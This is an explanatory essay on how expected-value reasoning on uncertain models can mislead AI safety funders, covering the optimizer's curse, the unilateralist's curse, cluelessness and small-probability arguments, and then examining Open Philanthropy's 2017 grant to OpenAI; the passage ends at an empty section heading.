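# Strategic errors in AI safety caused by confident expected-value reasoning on shaky models

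## What is an expected-value argument, and when does a bad result count as an error?

Expected-value reasoning is a way to choose between actions with uncertain results by listing each action's possible outcomes, assigning each outcome a value and a probability, and taking the action with the highest probability-weighted total. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, people have used this reasoning to justify large decisions, such as giving tens of millions of dollars to one laboratory, founding companies that build the technology their founders fear, backing candidates for Congress, and publicly calling for a halt. The probabilities were often small and mostly guesses, and the values were enormous. Several of these decisions turned out badly, or look as if they did. Whether they were mistakes depends on what the people who made them could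 have known.

### How the calculation works

An action's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. In Cold Takes' *Expected Value*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the example of a lottery ticket with an 80% chance of being worth nothing, a 15% chance of being worth $1, a chance just under 5% of being worth $10, and a one-in-a-million chance of being worth $100,000. The ticket's expected value is about 75 cents, 10 of which come from the jackpot. If the true odds of the jackpot were one in 100,000, the expected value would be about $1.65, but a buyer could scratch hundreds of tickets without noticing the difference.

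Donors make the same calculation with lives. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. This example comes from *Hits-Based Giving*, a statement of method by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

Real grants require more guesses than that. Open Philanthropy's staff often write a back-of-the-envelope estimate, a short calculation from a few guessed numbers, to help judge whether an action is worth its cost. Hickman (2025) notes in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* that they also consider a grantee's leadership and track record. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) gives four simplified examples, including one for a trial of adding atorvastatin,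 a cheap and common drug, to the standard treatment for tuberculosis.

| Part of the estimate | The staff's figure |
|---|---|
| Patients who would take the drug | 60% of 5.5 million, or 3.3 million |
| Deaths prevented in a year, if it works | 0.6% of those patients, roughly 19,900 |
| Payoff of one year's use | 27 years of healthy life per death, at $100,000 each: about $54 billion |
| Counterfactual | Without the grant, the drug comes into use one year later |
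| Probability that the trials succeed | 40% |
| Cost, with later trials and rollout | $7 million |

Forty percent of $54 billion, divided by $7 million, gives a return of about 3,000 to one. The benefits are measured in the funder's own unit, which Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines as the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The funder requires a return of about 2,000 to one, or roughly a year of healthy life for every $50, so the trial passed.

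The counterfactual row, which describes what would have happened without the action, deserves the most attention. An action's impact is the difference it makes compared with that alternative, so the grant gets credit for one year of earlier use, not for the drug itself. More than a year later, the staff revised their estimates. They cut the chance of success to about 30%, moved widespread adoption from 8 years away to 18, and raised the speed-up from one year to three. The first two changes lower the return, but the third raises it by more, so the grant looked better than before. The estimate could as easily have moved the other way. If the grant had brought the drug forward by only seven months, the return on the original figures would have been about 1,800, below the minimum. Although a trial can show whether atorvastatin saves lives, it can't show when the drug would have come into use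 without Open Philanthropy's grant.

### Who reasons this way, and why

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find, by evidence and calculation, how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy, a funder that developed alongside the movement, began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By the time it was renamed Coefficient Giving, it had funded AI safety for ten years and helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion in total (Coefficient Giving, 2025). AI is only one of its causes. It has also committed $4.5 billion over three years to GiveWell's global-health recommendations, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026). Still, it is by far the largest funder of AI safety.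 The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose figures are partly guesses, estimates that it gave about $400 million in 2025, while the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, gave $60 million.

The other main actors are AI companies whose founders cited safety as a reason for starting them, above all OpenAI and Anthropic. Donors and companies have become hard to separate. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if the two companies list their shares. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on what those companies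 are worth. This dependence is also a reason for some care in judging whether founding them was wise, since many of the people best placed to judge have a stake in the answer.

People who use expected-value reasoning in AI safety do so mostly because of the stakes they see. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than ten thousand trillion lives (10^16), on assumptions that Bostrom called conservative. At 10^16 lives, an action that lowers the risk by a millionth of one percentage point (one part in a hundred million) is worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad quotes this passage in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* to dispute it, and argues that such estimates have been inflated.

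Even if Bostrom's figure is right, it doesn't show whether a given action reduces the risk or raises it. The figure is so large that an action can look worthwhile despite almost any doubt about how much it helps, but an action that raises the risk by the same millionth of a percentage point has an expected loss of a hundred million lives. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action does good or harm on balance, as distinct from not knowing how much. Funding an AI company involves a great deal of sign uncertainty, whereas the tuberculosis trial involved little.

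Feedback is also scarce. A company that loses money eventually closes, but a donor who funds the wrong thing can carry on for years, and Coefficient Giving lists poor feedback among the reasons philanthropy works badly. Existential risk is an extreme case, because a year without a catastrophe is little evidence of whether last year's grants helped. When the goal is something like a lower chance of a global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants "less illuminating", and its staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and rankings. Its estimation methods are most developed in global health, which is why the worked example above concerns tuberculosis.

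Effective altruists share a willingness to act on rough probabilities. *Expected value*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that people have to act under uncertainty anyway, and that a rough guess can be better than no idea. That seems right as far as it goes, since someone who refuses to name a probability still acts as if it were high or low, and a stated number at least gives others something to argue with. But 80,000 Hours treats expected value as an ideal and warns that explicit estimates often go wrong because of faulty models and missing factors. It uses few of them in its own work, preferring rules of thumb such as how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, so critics who think the movement's doctrine is to decide everything by calculation are mistaken. It also does not generally endorse doing harm in one's career for the sake of a positive expected value.

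Another argument for expected value comes from the long run. If you scratched off a billion of Karnofsky's tickets, the total would come very close to $850 million. The same holds for a billion different tickets, provided their results are independent. So a person who makes many separate bets and always picks the highest expected value should end up ahead. It is doubtful that this applies to AI safety, where the big decisions are few and many of them rest on the same beliefs about how AI will develop. If one fails because those beliefs are wrong, the others may fail too. 80,000 Hours advises near-indifference to risk only for actors who are small compared with others working on the same cause and whose results are not correlated with theirs, and by the bulletin's figures Open Philanthropy is not small.

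Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, defends risk-taking as "hits-based giving", which means funding many projects that will probably fail because a few large successes are expected to make up for the failures. In 2016 it said it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. It cites the research behind the contraceptive pill and Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which private donors paid for when much of the scientific or medical establishment held back. A list of famous successes cannot show how many similar bets failed, but Coefficient Giving also names some of its own disappointments, including advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, for which most of the proposed funding never came. It also suspects that its models and intuitions err more often toward optimism than pessimism. One reason to expect this is that the option with the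 highest estimate tends to be overestimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

### The test for an error

If a funder expects nine projects in ten to fail, a project's failure does not by itself show that funding it was a mistake. But expecting failures does not excuse all of them, so we need something other than the result to tell good bets from bad ones.

In each case that follows, a decision counts as an error if a careful person, with the information available at the time, would have seen that the conclusion depended on a doubtful assumption.

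"Carried" needs some care, because nearly every estimate contains a doubtful assumption. Another of Open Philanthropy's examples is a $350,000 grant to develop a handheld scanner that detects lead in paint. The staff estimated a return of about 6,500. They then set each guess in turn to the pessimistic end of its range, and the return stayed above 2,000 every time. This check is reassuring, but it changes only one number at a time. If the countries that adopt the scanner have 10% of the lead burden instead of 20%, and developing it deserves 5% of the credit for the results instead of 10%, the return falls to about 1,600 and the grant fails. Both of the lower figures are within the staff's own ranges.

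The estimate is therefore a shaky model, a set of assumptions whose plausible alternatives would change the recommendation or reverse its sign. The grant was still not an error. The staff's ranges for those two guesses extend further up than down (to 40% and to 20%), so averaging over the plausible values would still support the grant, and the worst likely outcome was wasting a modest sum of money. An assumption carries a conclusion when giving the plausible alternatives their fair weight would overturn that conclusion. Uncertainties that roughly cancel out do not overturn it, but correcting a guess that is biased in one direction can, and so can including a neglected chance of serious harm.

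"Available then" covers published objections and facts that ordinary checking would have turned up, but not what happened afterwards. People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave people descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, along with how each had turned out. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had, but their ratings of the thinking behind a decision still shifted with its result. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of that experiment with 692, found a similar effect.

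Decisions and results therefore need separate columns.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | Open Philanthropy funds the tuberculosis trial and the drug works. | Open Philanthropy funds the same trial and the drug fails, which its staff thought more likely than not. |
| **Error** | Someone hears that a free beer has a 1% chance of containing poison, assumes it is safe, drinks it and is fine. | The same person drinks the same beer on the same assumption, and it contains poison. |

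In 80,000 Hours' beer example, ninety-nine drinkers in a hundred will get a free drink and think they chose well. People whose gambles on AI succeeded risk making the same mistake, so the test must apply as strictly to them as to people whose gambles failed.

Results still provide some evidence about whether a decision was good. Baron and Hershey accept that someone who knows only that a decision ended in disaster may reasonably start by suspecting that it was a bad one. A long run of results is stronger evidence. If fifty independent grants each had a 10% chance of success, all fifty would fail only about once in two hundred tries, so a funder with fifty failures should conclude that the 10% was wrong. The largest decisions in AI safety are rarely repeated that often. For most of them, the better evidence is what people wrote at the time, especially people who doubted the assumption in question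 and gave good reasons. An objection alone is not enough, because somebody objects to almost every decision.

### Three kinds of case

Failed bets by effective altruists differ a good deal in how much calculation went into them, though critics tend to blame expected-value reasoning for them all. Each later section states which of three kinds its case belongs to.

In an explicit calculation, someone writes down probabilities and payoffs before deciding. Anyone can redo the calculation and find which number decided the result, as with the seven months in the tuberculosis estimate. Errors are therefore easiest to prove in explicit calculations, which puts people who show their working at a slight disadvantage.

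More often, people make expected-value arguments in words, without numbers. They argue that even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, or of steering a powerful company, justifies the cost. Much of AI safety's funding was probably justified this way, given how Open Philanthropy handles grants against global catastrophes. These arguments have the same structure as a calculation, but a critic has to reconstruct the assumption the argument depended on, and can easily arrive at a sillier one than the person actually held. The wording from the time therefore matters more than any numbers a critic supplies later.

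People describe some decisions as calculations only afterwards. Years later, a founder or a journalist may explain a choice as a bet with odds and a payoff, though nothing written at the time shows that anyone weighed the odds. Such a decision may have been bad, but if it came from ambition, haste or trust in a friend rather than from an estimate, a better estimate would not have prevented it.

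## How can an expected-value estimate mislead when its arithmetic is right?

An expected-value estimate with correct arithmetic can still be ten times too high, or favor an action that does harm. Between 2006 and 2016, statisticians and philosophers described most of the ways this happens, and several of them belonged to the effective altruism movement or worked closely with it. Most of the decisions in later sections came after these warnings, so the people who made those decisions could have known about the problems, and a few had helped write the warnings.

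### The best-looking option

Suppose a donor estimates the value of many projects, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The top-ranked project probably ranks first partly because its value was overestimated, so the donor should expect it to do less good than the estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer’s curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option expects an average of 0.85 but gets zero.

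Longer lists and noisier estimates widen the gap. Take 100 projects whose true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking project has an estimate of about 5.6 on average. To find what it is really worth, multiply the estimate by a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

Here the weight is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the project is worth about 1.1. The best of the hundred projects is worth about 2.5, but the donor can't tell which one it is.

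If all the estimates are equally noisy, the top project is still the right choice, because the weight shrinks every estimate by the same proportion. But the donor can go wrong when comparing the 5.6 with a well-understood alternative outside the list. If that alternative is worth 2, the donor will give it up for a project worth 1.1.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the difference in noise distorts the ranking of the options. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a donor choosing among fifteen well-studied projects and fifteen speculative ones. The two kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates for the speculative projects were four times as large.

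| | Well-studied | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of true effects (lives saved) | 100 | 100 |
| Spread of errors | 50 | 200 |
| Estimate for the best-looking project, on average | about 194 | about 388 |
| Lives that project really saves, on average | about 155 | about 78 |

A donor who funded the highest estimate chose a speculative project 93% of the time, and was usually wrong to do so. This result depends heavily on the spread of true effects assumed in the first row of the table. If the speculative projects' true effects had a spread of 400, the weight would be 0.8 for both kinds of project, and the donor would be right to prefer the speculative ones. Funders who practice hits-based giving are counting on a spread like this. They may be right, but a wide spread of estimates doesn't show that the true effects vary as widely, because large errors would produce the same spread.

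In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky argued that even a single estimate, not chosen from a list, should be adjusted toward a prior, meaning what one would have expected of such an action beforehand. The rougher the estimate, the larger the adjustment should be. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted its ratings this way by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66, to each beer's real ones. By its formula, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

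Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. In one of his results, the prior for an action's value has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates the value at X with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so making the claim bigger without adding evidence makes the action look worse. The usual way of being cautious is to grant that the estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless, but that leaves a value of 0.0001X, which still grows without limit as X grows.

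The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the essay, agreed that people should adjust estimates toward a prior but objected to the shape of the essay's prior. On a bell curve, an action a hundred standard deviations better than usual is practically impossible, so no rough estimate could reveal one. Ord thought that neither the bell curve nor its logarithmic version suited cases with extreme stakes, while Karnofsky thought both were reasonable approximations. The disagreement matters for AI safety because a prior with a thinner tail leaves fewer enormous successes for hits-based giving to find.

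Nobody knows the right prior for a charity, let alone for a grant to an AI laboratory. Even BeerAdvocate had no formal reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews, and its rankings changed dramatically when it gave its prior less weight. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that funders seldom have the records a real Bayesian correction requires, and that Karnofsky's recommended approach is closer to ordinary critical thinking than to mathematics. Karnofsky had already conceded much of this, writing that people can rarely calculate the adjustment formally. We can be fairly confident that we should lower a rough, high estimate, but much less confident about how far to lower it.

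### Optimism multiplies

Estimates of the value of AI safety work often multiply several guesses, such as the chance of a catastrophe, the share of that risk a field of research could remove, and the chance that one project makes a difference to the field. If six factors are each 1.5 times their true value, their product is about 11 times its true value (1.5⁶), though none of the six would look outlandish to a reviewer. If the errors are instead independent, and each factor is equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or too low, the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. A bias that raises every factor, such as a donor's liking for the people who would get the money, therefore distorts the estimate more than random errors of the same size.

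GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* examines a major disease control report's estimate that treating children for intestinal worms cost $3.41 per year of healthy life gained. GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet and corrected five errors, which raised the figure to $326.43. Nearly all of the original benefit had come from one symptom, lasting cognitive impairment due to roundworm. The spreadsheet counted children at risk of the symptom as children who had it (a twentyfold overstatement), applied the figure to too small a population (about fivefold), and used a severity score copied from a published table that belonged to a different symptom (nineteenfold). Together these errors inflated the benefit from that symptom almost 2,000 times. The cost per year of healthy life rose only 96-fold after the corrections because the estimate also included other benefits.

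The chapter had eighteen authors, including leading experts on these worms. GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too pessimistic, and its own best guess was between $30 and $80.

Multiplication can also make a risk look too small. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith modeled catastrophe from power-seeking AI in 2021 as six conditions that must all hold, while Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modeled it as several conditions, any one of which would be enough. Suppose each of six required conditions has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, but a cautious writer puts each at 60%. The estimated risk is then 5% instead of 53%, the same elevenfold error in the other direction. The choice of structure can matter even more. If six independent conditions each have a 10% chance, the risk is one in a million when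 all of them must hold and 47% when any one is enough.

Bates adds in *Dissolving AI Risk* that in models with several required steps, the spread around each step's estimate matters at least as much as the estimate itself. Suppose each of the six steps is equally likely to have a 30% or a 90% chance of happening. The average risk is about 5%, the same as if every step had a 60% chance, but about two times in three the true risk is lower than that. An expected-value calculation uses the average, so the spread doesn't by itself weaken the case for acting. But it does make it valuable to find out which steps are likely before spending the money.

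### The argument itself may be wrong

When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote this out with X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds about one in a million to the probability of disaster, so the expert's one in a billion hardly matters. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers faced the scrutiny that those in top journals get,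 and many flawed papers don't merit retraction.

They apply the equation mainly to the Large Hadron Collider, but they also examine the safety case for an earlier particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Physicists had used an argument of about thirty steps to put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. It did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and stars having survived natural collisions, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however rare such planets were. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. They repaired the argument and arrived at an even lower bound, so the machine was apparently safe, but the original level of confidence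 had not been justified.

Research on overconfidence can contain errors too. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that a faulty simulation had produced wrong figures for expected disappointment in their own paper, although the general pattern held.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle, raising a tiny estimate of risk and lowering a near-certain forecast of disaster. A donor can apply the same equation to values. If a grant is worth 100 when the argument for it is sound and nothing when it isn't, a 50% chance of a flaw only halves its expected value. Half of an astronomical payoff is still astronomical, which is why Karnofsky thought discounts of this kind much too weak. But if the grant does 200 of harm when the argument fails, its expected value is −50. Discounting only for the chance that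 the grant is worthless leaves out this possible harm, so the donor also needs to estimate what the grant would do if the argument were wrong.

### Missing terms and the wrong sign

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen. As Ord and colleagues recount, the designers understood the underlying physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

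In AI, the terms missing from an estimate are often other people's reactions. A rival laboratory may hurry when a new competitor appears, and an industry may spend heavily against a candidate whom safety donors support. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of lowering existential risk by two percentage points, for an expected benefit of 0.1 points. If it also has a 20% chance of provoking a rival into cutting corners, which would raise the risk by one point, the expected harm is 0.2 points, and the project does more harm than good on average. These numbers are invented, but none is extreme.

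Varying each guess across its plausible range, as Open Philanthropy's staff did for the lead scanner, would not reveal this error. The donor can halve or double the 5% and the two points and still get a positive result, because the calculation leaves out the rival's reaction, which amounts to assuming it is zero.

Some donors defend leaving out factors they can't quantify by saying that these seem as likely to help as to harm. Karnofsky wrote the 2011 essay largely to rebut this idea. Even when unquantified factors are balanced, they make the estimate less reliable, so it should be adjusted further toward the prior. Competitors' reactions are often not balanced, because competitors are trying to win. But a rival may copy a safety practice to protect its reputation, and people who start safety-minded companies have counted on such reactions. A good estimate would include both kinds. In the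 comments on the essay, Amodei warned that once numbers are on the page "all the caveats and uncertainties seem to disappear".

### When one actor is enough

Errors of judgment do more damage when many people can take the same step. Suppose ten laboratories or donors consider a harmful action, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. With twenty actors, that chance rises to 88%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the selection is among people, and whoever acts is likely to be the one whose error most favored the action.

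The result is the same even if each of the ten is careful, well-meaning and 90% reliable. If they voted and acted only if at least six were in favor, the chance of taking the harmful step would fall to about one in 7,000. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend that people in this position defer to the group in some way.

The 65% depends on two conditions that many real cases meet only partly. One actor must be able to do the harm alone, as when someone publishes a dangerous discovery. The errors must also be independent, but people who read the same essays and trust the same advisers tend to make the same ones. If all ten err together, the chance falls back to 10%, but a vote no longer helps. The same arithmetic applies to a beneficial step that needs everyone's consent. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the group will block it 65% of the time.

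### Effects that nobody can foresee

However many reactions a donor includes, the estimate will leave out some of the action's later effects. The philosopher Hilary Greaves addressed this problem in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Often the unforeseeable effects give no reason to prefer one choice to another. In an example from Ord and colleagues, dropping a pencil might conceivably lead to the end of the world, but so might not dropping it. Greaves argues that we may treat such possibilities as cancelling out.

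Other cases are harder because there are real reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria changes the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good in the long run and that it is bad. AI safety research can pose the same problem. A method that makes models easier to control may prevent an accident, but it may also speed up their development by making them more useful.

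Greaves suggests that in such cases a reasonable person may have a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Suppose a grant will either save a million lives or cause a million deaths, and the probability that it saves them is between 40% and 60%. Its expected value is then between −200,000 and +200,000 lives, and more careful multiplication will not narrow that range.

Andreas Mogensen took the argument further in 2021, arguing that under one permissive rule for choosing with ranges of probability, we cannot say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to sick children. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject the rule. Greaves has since proposed instead choosing work that aims directly at the long-term future, such as reducing the risk of extinction, so that its main long-run effect is at least the intended one.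 This helps only if the donor knows whether the work raises or lowers the risk, and people often disagree about that in AI.

Cluelessness alone can't show that a particular decision was an error, because it is as much an objection to doing nothing as to acting. It becomes a useful criticism when someone can name the opposing effects, but the problem is then that the estimate is missing terms for those effects.

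### Is a 1% chance enough?

Many arguments for reducing existential risk can fall back on a small probability. When a skeptic says that some claim about the future is implausible and lacks evidence, the defender answers that it surely has at least a 1% chance, and that this is enough when the stakes are so high. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025).

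Thorstad's main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis. In its strong form, existential risk is high now, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Estimates that reducing existential risk has astronomical value depend on something like this. If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one more. Thorstad (2022) therefore argues, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, that believing in high levels of risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it.

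Thorstad thinks the gambit fails because anyone can invent a claim with enormous stakes. Thorstad imagines a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, and gives it a probability far below 1%. Detailed claims about the distant future exclude one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who assigns 1% to one of them needs to justify that number. If someone also uses the gambit on ten independent claims, giving each a probability of 1%, the probability that all ten are true is only 1 in 10²⁰.

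Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticizes, replied that Thorstad had mistaken a point about logic for a claim about the numbers. Even if the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, Chappell argued, it still belongs in an expected-value calculation unless its probability is negligible. He also denied that defenders carry a special burden of proof, since each side finds the other's starting point implausible. Another commenter, David Mathers, noted that the hypothesis, unlike the carols, has something in its favor, because people generally want to survive and can be expected to work at it.

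Chappell is right about the logic, and the 2022 paper moved too quickly from "probably false" to doubts about the importance of existential risk. But Thorstad is right that 1% is a substantial claim and needs support. Sign uncertainty is a further difficulty, because a 1% chance of preventing extinction does not justify a project that has a 2% chance of causing it.

### Does it help to refuse to estimate?

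Some people conclude from problems like these that nobody should put numbers on such questions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a version of this argument about forecasts of human extinction. The standard reply is that people who refuse to estimate still guess, but leave their guesses unstated. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and argues that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

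This is a good answer to the argument that cluelessness is a reason not to choose, because a donor with money to give will choose something anyway. It also refutes the idea that intuition avoids the other problems. Ranking causes by gut feeling is still subject to the optimizer's curse and, as titotal observes, adds a new source of error. Optimistic assumptions also compound in unwritten reasoning, where they are harder to find. GiveWell, for example, could not have traced the deworming errors without the spreadsheet.

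However, the reply that a donor must use some number does not justify using the highest one on the list, assuming that the argument is sound, or leaving out the rivals. It also does not address the unilateralist's curse, which depends on how many people can act and would persist even if all of them published their calculations. It is only a partial answer to Thorstad, because a skeptic who gives the time of perils a probability of one in a trillion has still made an estimate.

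The former GiveWell analyst rejects the reply, arguing that ignorance does not have to be turned into a probability. Asked for the chance that scientists will emulate a whole human brain within a lifetime, the analyst might say one in 10,000, then on reflection one in 100, and settle on one in 1,000. An estimate that changes this easily can determine whether a large grant is made. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* raises a similar worry: if good evidence and weak evidence both produce an estimate of 50%, the calculation treats them alike, although most people would rightly hesitate longer over the weakly supported one. A donor can accept this and still write the numbers down, as long as each is accompanied by a note of where it came from.

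## Was Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI a mistake?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory founded fifteen months earlier to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely. Open Philanthropy had never given nearly as much to any other group working on risks from AI. Its staff explained the decision at some length, but they made their expected-value argument in words, without publishing a probability of success or an estimate of the payoff.

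### What Open Philanthropy hoped to gain

The money was a minor part of the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected general support for OpenAI to be "likely beneficial on its own", but wrote that the argument for the grant depended on the partnership, particularly the chance to play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to oversee OpenAI's work in those areas with one other director. He expected to push for research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) and for serious analysis of future policy problems.

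Open Philanthropy also hoped for benefits that didn't require OpenAI to change, such as learning which ways of reducing risk were likely to work, getting to know leading researchers, and making safety a more respectable subject in the field.

Open Philanthropy's staff expected the size of the grant to surprise readers, and explained that they were willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". They thought the whole cause would matter most if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a huge scale) arrived within 20 years. If it did, they thought it fairly likely that OpenAI would be "extraordinarily important", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing the risks. They also gave a reason that needed no forecast. Because it is so hard to plan ten years ahead, they preferred a relationship that would help them respond to many situations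 over a research grant aimed at one, a sensible choice when every model of the future is shaky.

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant in response. The two organizations already had close ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

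Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this on its page about the grant, but did not connect it to an earlier passage in which the staff named OpenAI and DeepMind as the best laboratories to get involved with and said they had relied largely on their technical advisers. At least two of those advisers worked for one of the two laboratories. The advice was good, and Open Philanthropy also consulted other laboratories and safety groups. Still, a funder should be a little less sure that a laboratory matters when some of the advice comes from that laboratory's employees.

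Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, before any renewal. The staff wanted to know whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still among the leading research groups, and whether the two organizations still agreed about the risks. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force" for reducing risk, or whether Karnofsky's involvement was helping it become one. The staff promised to carry out these reviews but didn't promise to publish them, and in April 2024, four years after the grant's term ended, the grant page still contained none. The staff may have answered these questions privately, but outsiders can't check their answers.

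### The harm that the staff left out

The forecast about OpenAI's importance was right. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, quotes Musk, an early donor and board member, testifying that OpenAI had become an $800 billion company. But the forecast doesn't show that the grant did good, because OpenAI's importance multiplies any harm as well as any benefit:

value of the grant = importance of OpenAI × (benefit of influence − harm of strengthening it)

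Open Philanthropy's appeal to a small chance of very large impact does not settle the difference in brackets, which determines whether the grant's expected value is positive or negative. Its staff wrote a good deal about the benefit of influence but did not discuss the possibility that their money or endorsement would speed up the development of dangerous systems.

Open Philanthropy was more careful about the grant's benefit than its critics sometimes suggest. It called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us", but it also described an earlier disagreement over OpenAI's initial emphasis on distributing AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy thought could either reduce or increase the risks. In 2017 its staff no longer knew of any clear disagreement, but said they wouldn't be surprised if one arose later. They also didn't claim that a board seat would give them control. Loeber's *A Timeline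 of the OpenAI Board*, which reconstructs the membership from tax filings and archived web pages, lists Karnofsky as one of six directors at the end of 2017, so he could raise a subject at every meeting but couldn't win a vote alone.

The blogger Hoffman (2017) raised the missing harm within weeks, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. OpenAI's backers had pledged a billion dollars, and $30 million was only 3% of that. Hoffman argued that if the money made no real difference to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously the endorsement of a leading funder of AI safety. A year later, someone deciding where to work or give would see OpenAI among that funder's safety grants and take this as approval. If the money did make a difference, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organization that Hoffman believed increased the risk.

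Commenters replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed anyone's approval. One thought the deal might be a trial that Open Philanthropy could extend if the partnership proved valuable. Hoffman's dilemma also depends on the disputed assumption that a stronger OpenAI was bad for the world. But Hoffman did identify two ways the grant could do harm. Hoffman published the argument after the decision but used little beyond Open Philanthropy's own explanation, so the staff could have thought of it themselves.

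### What became of the board seat

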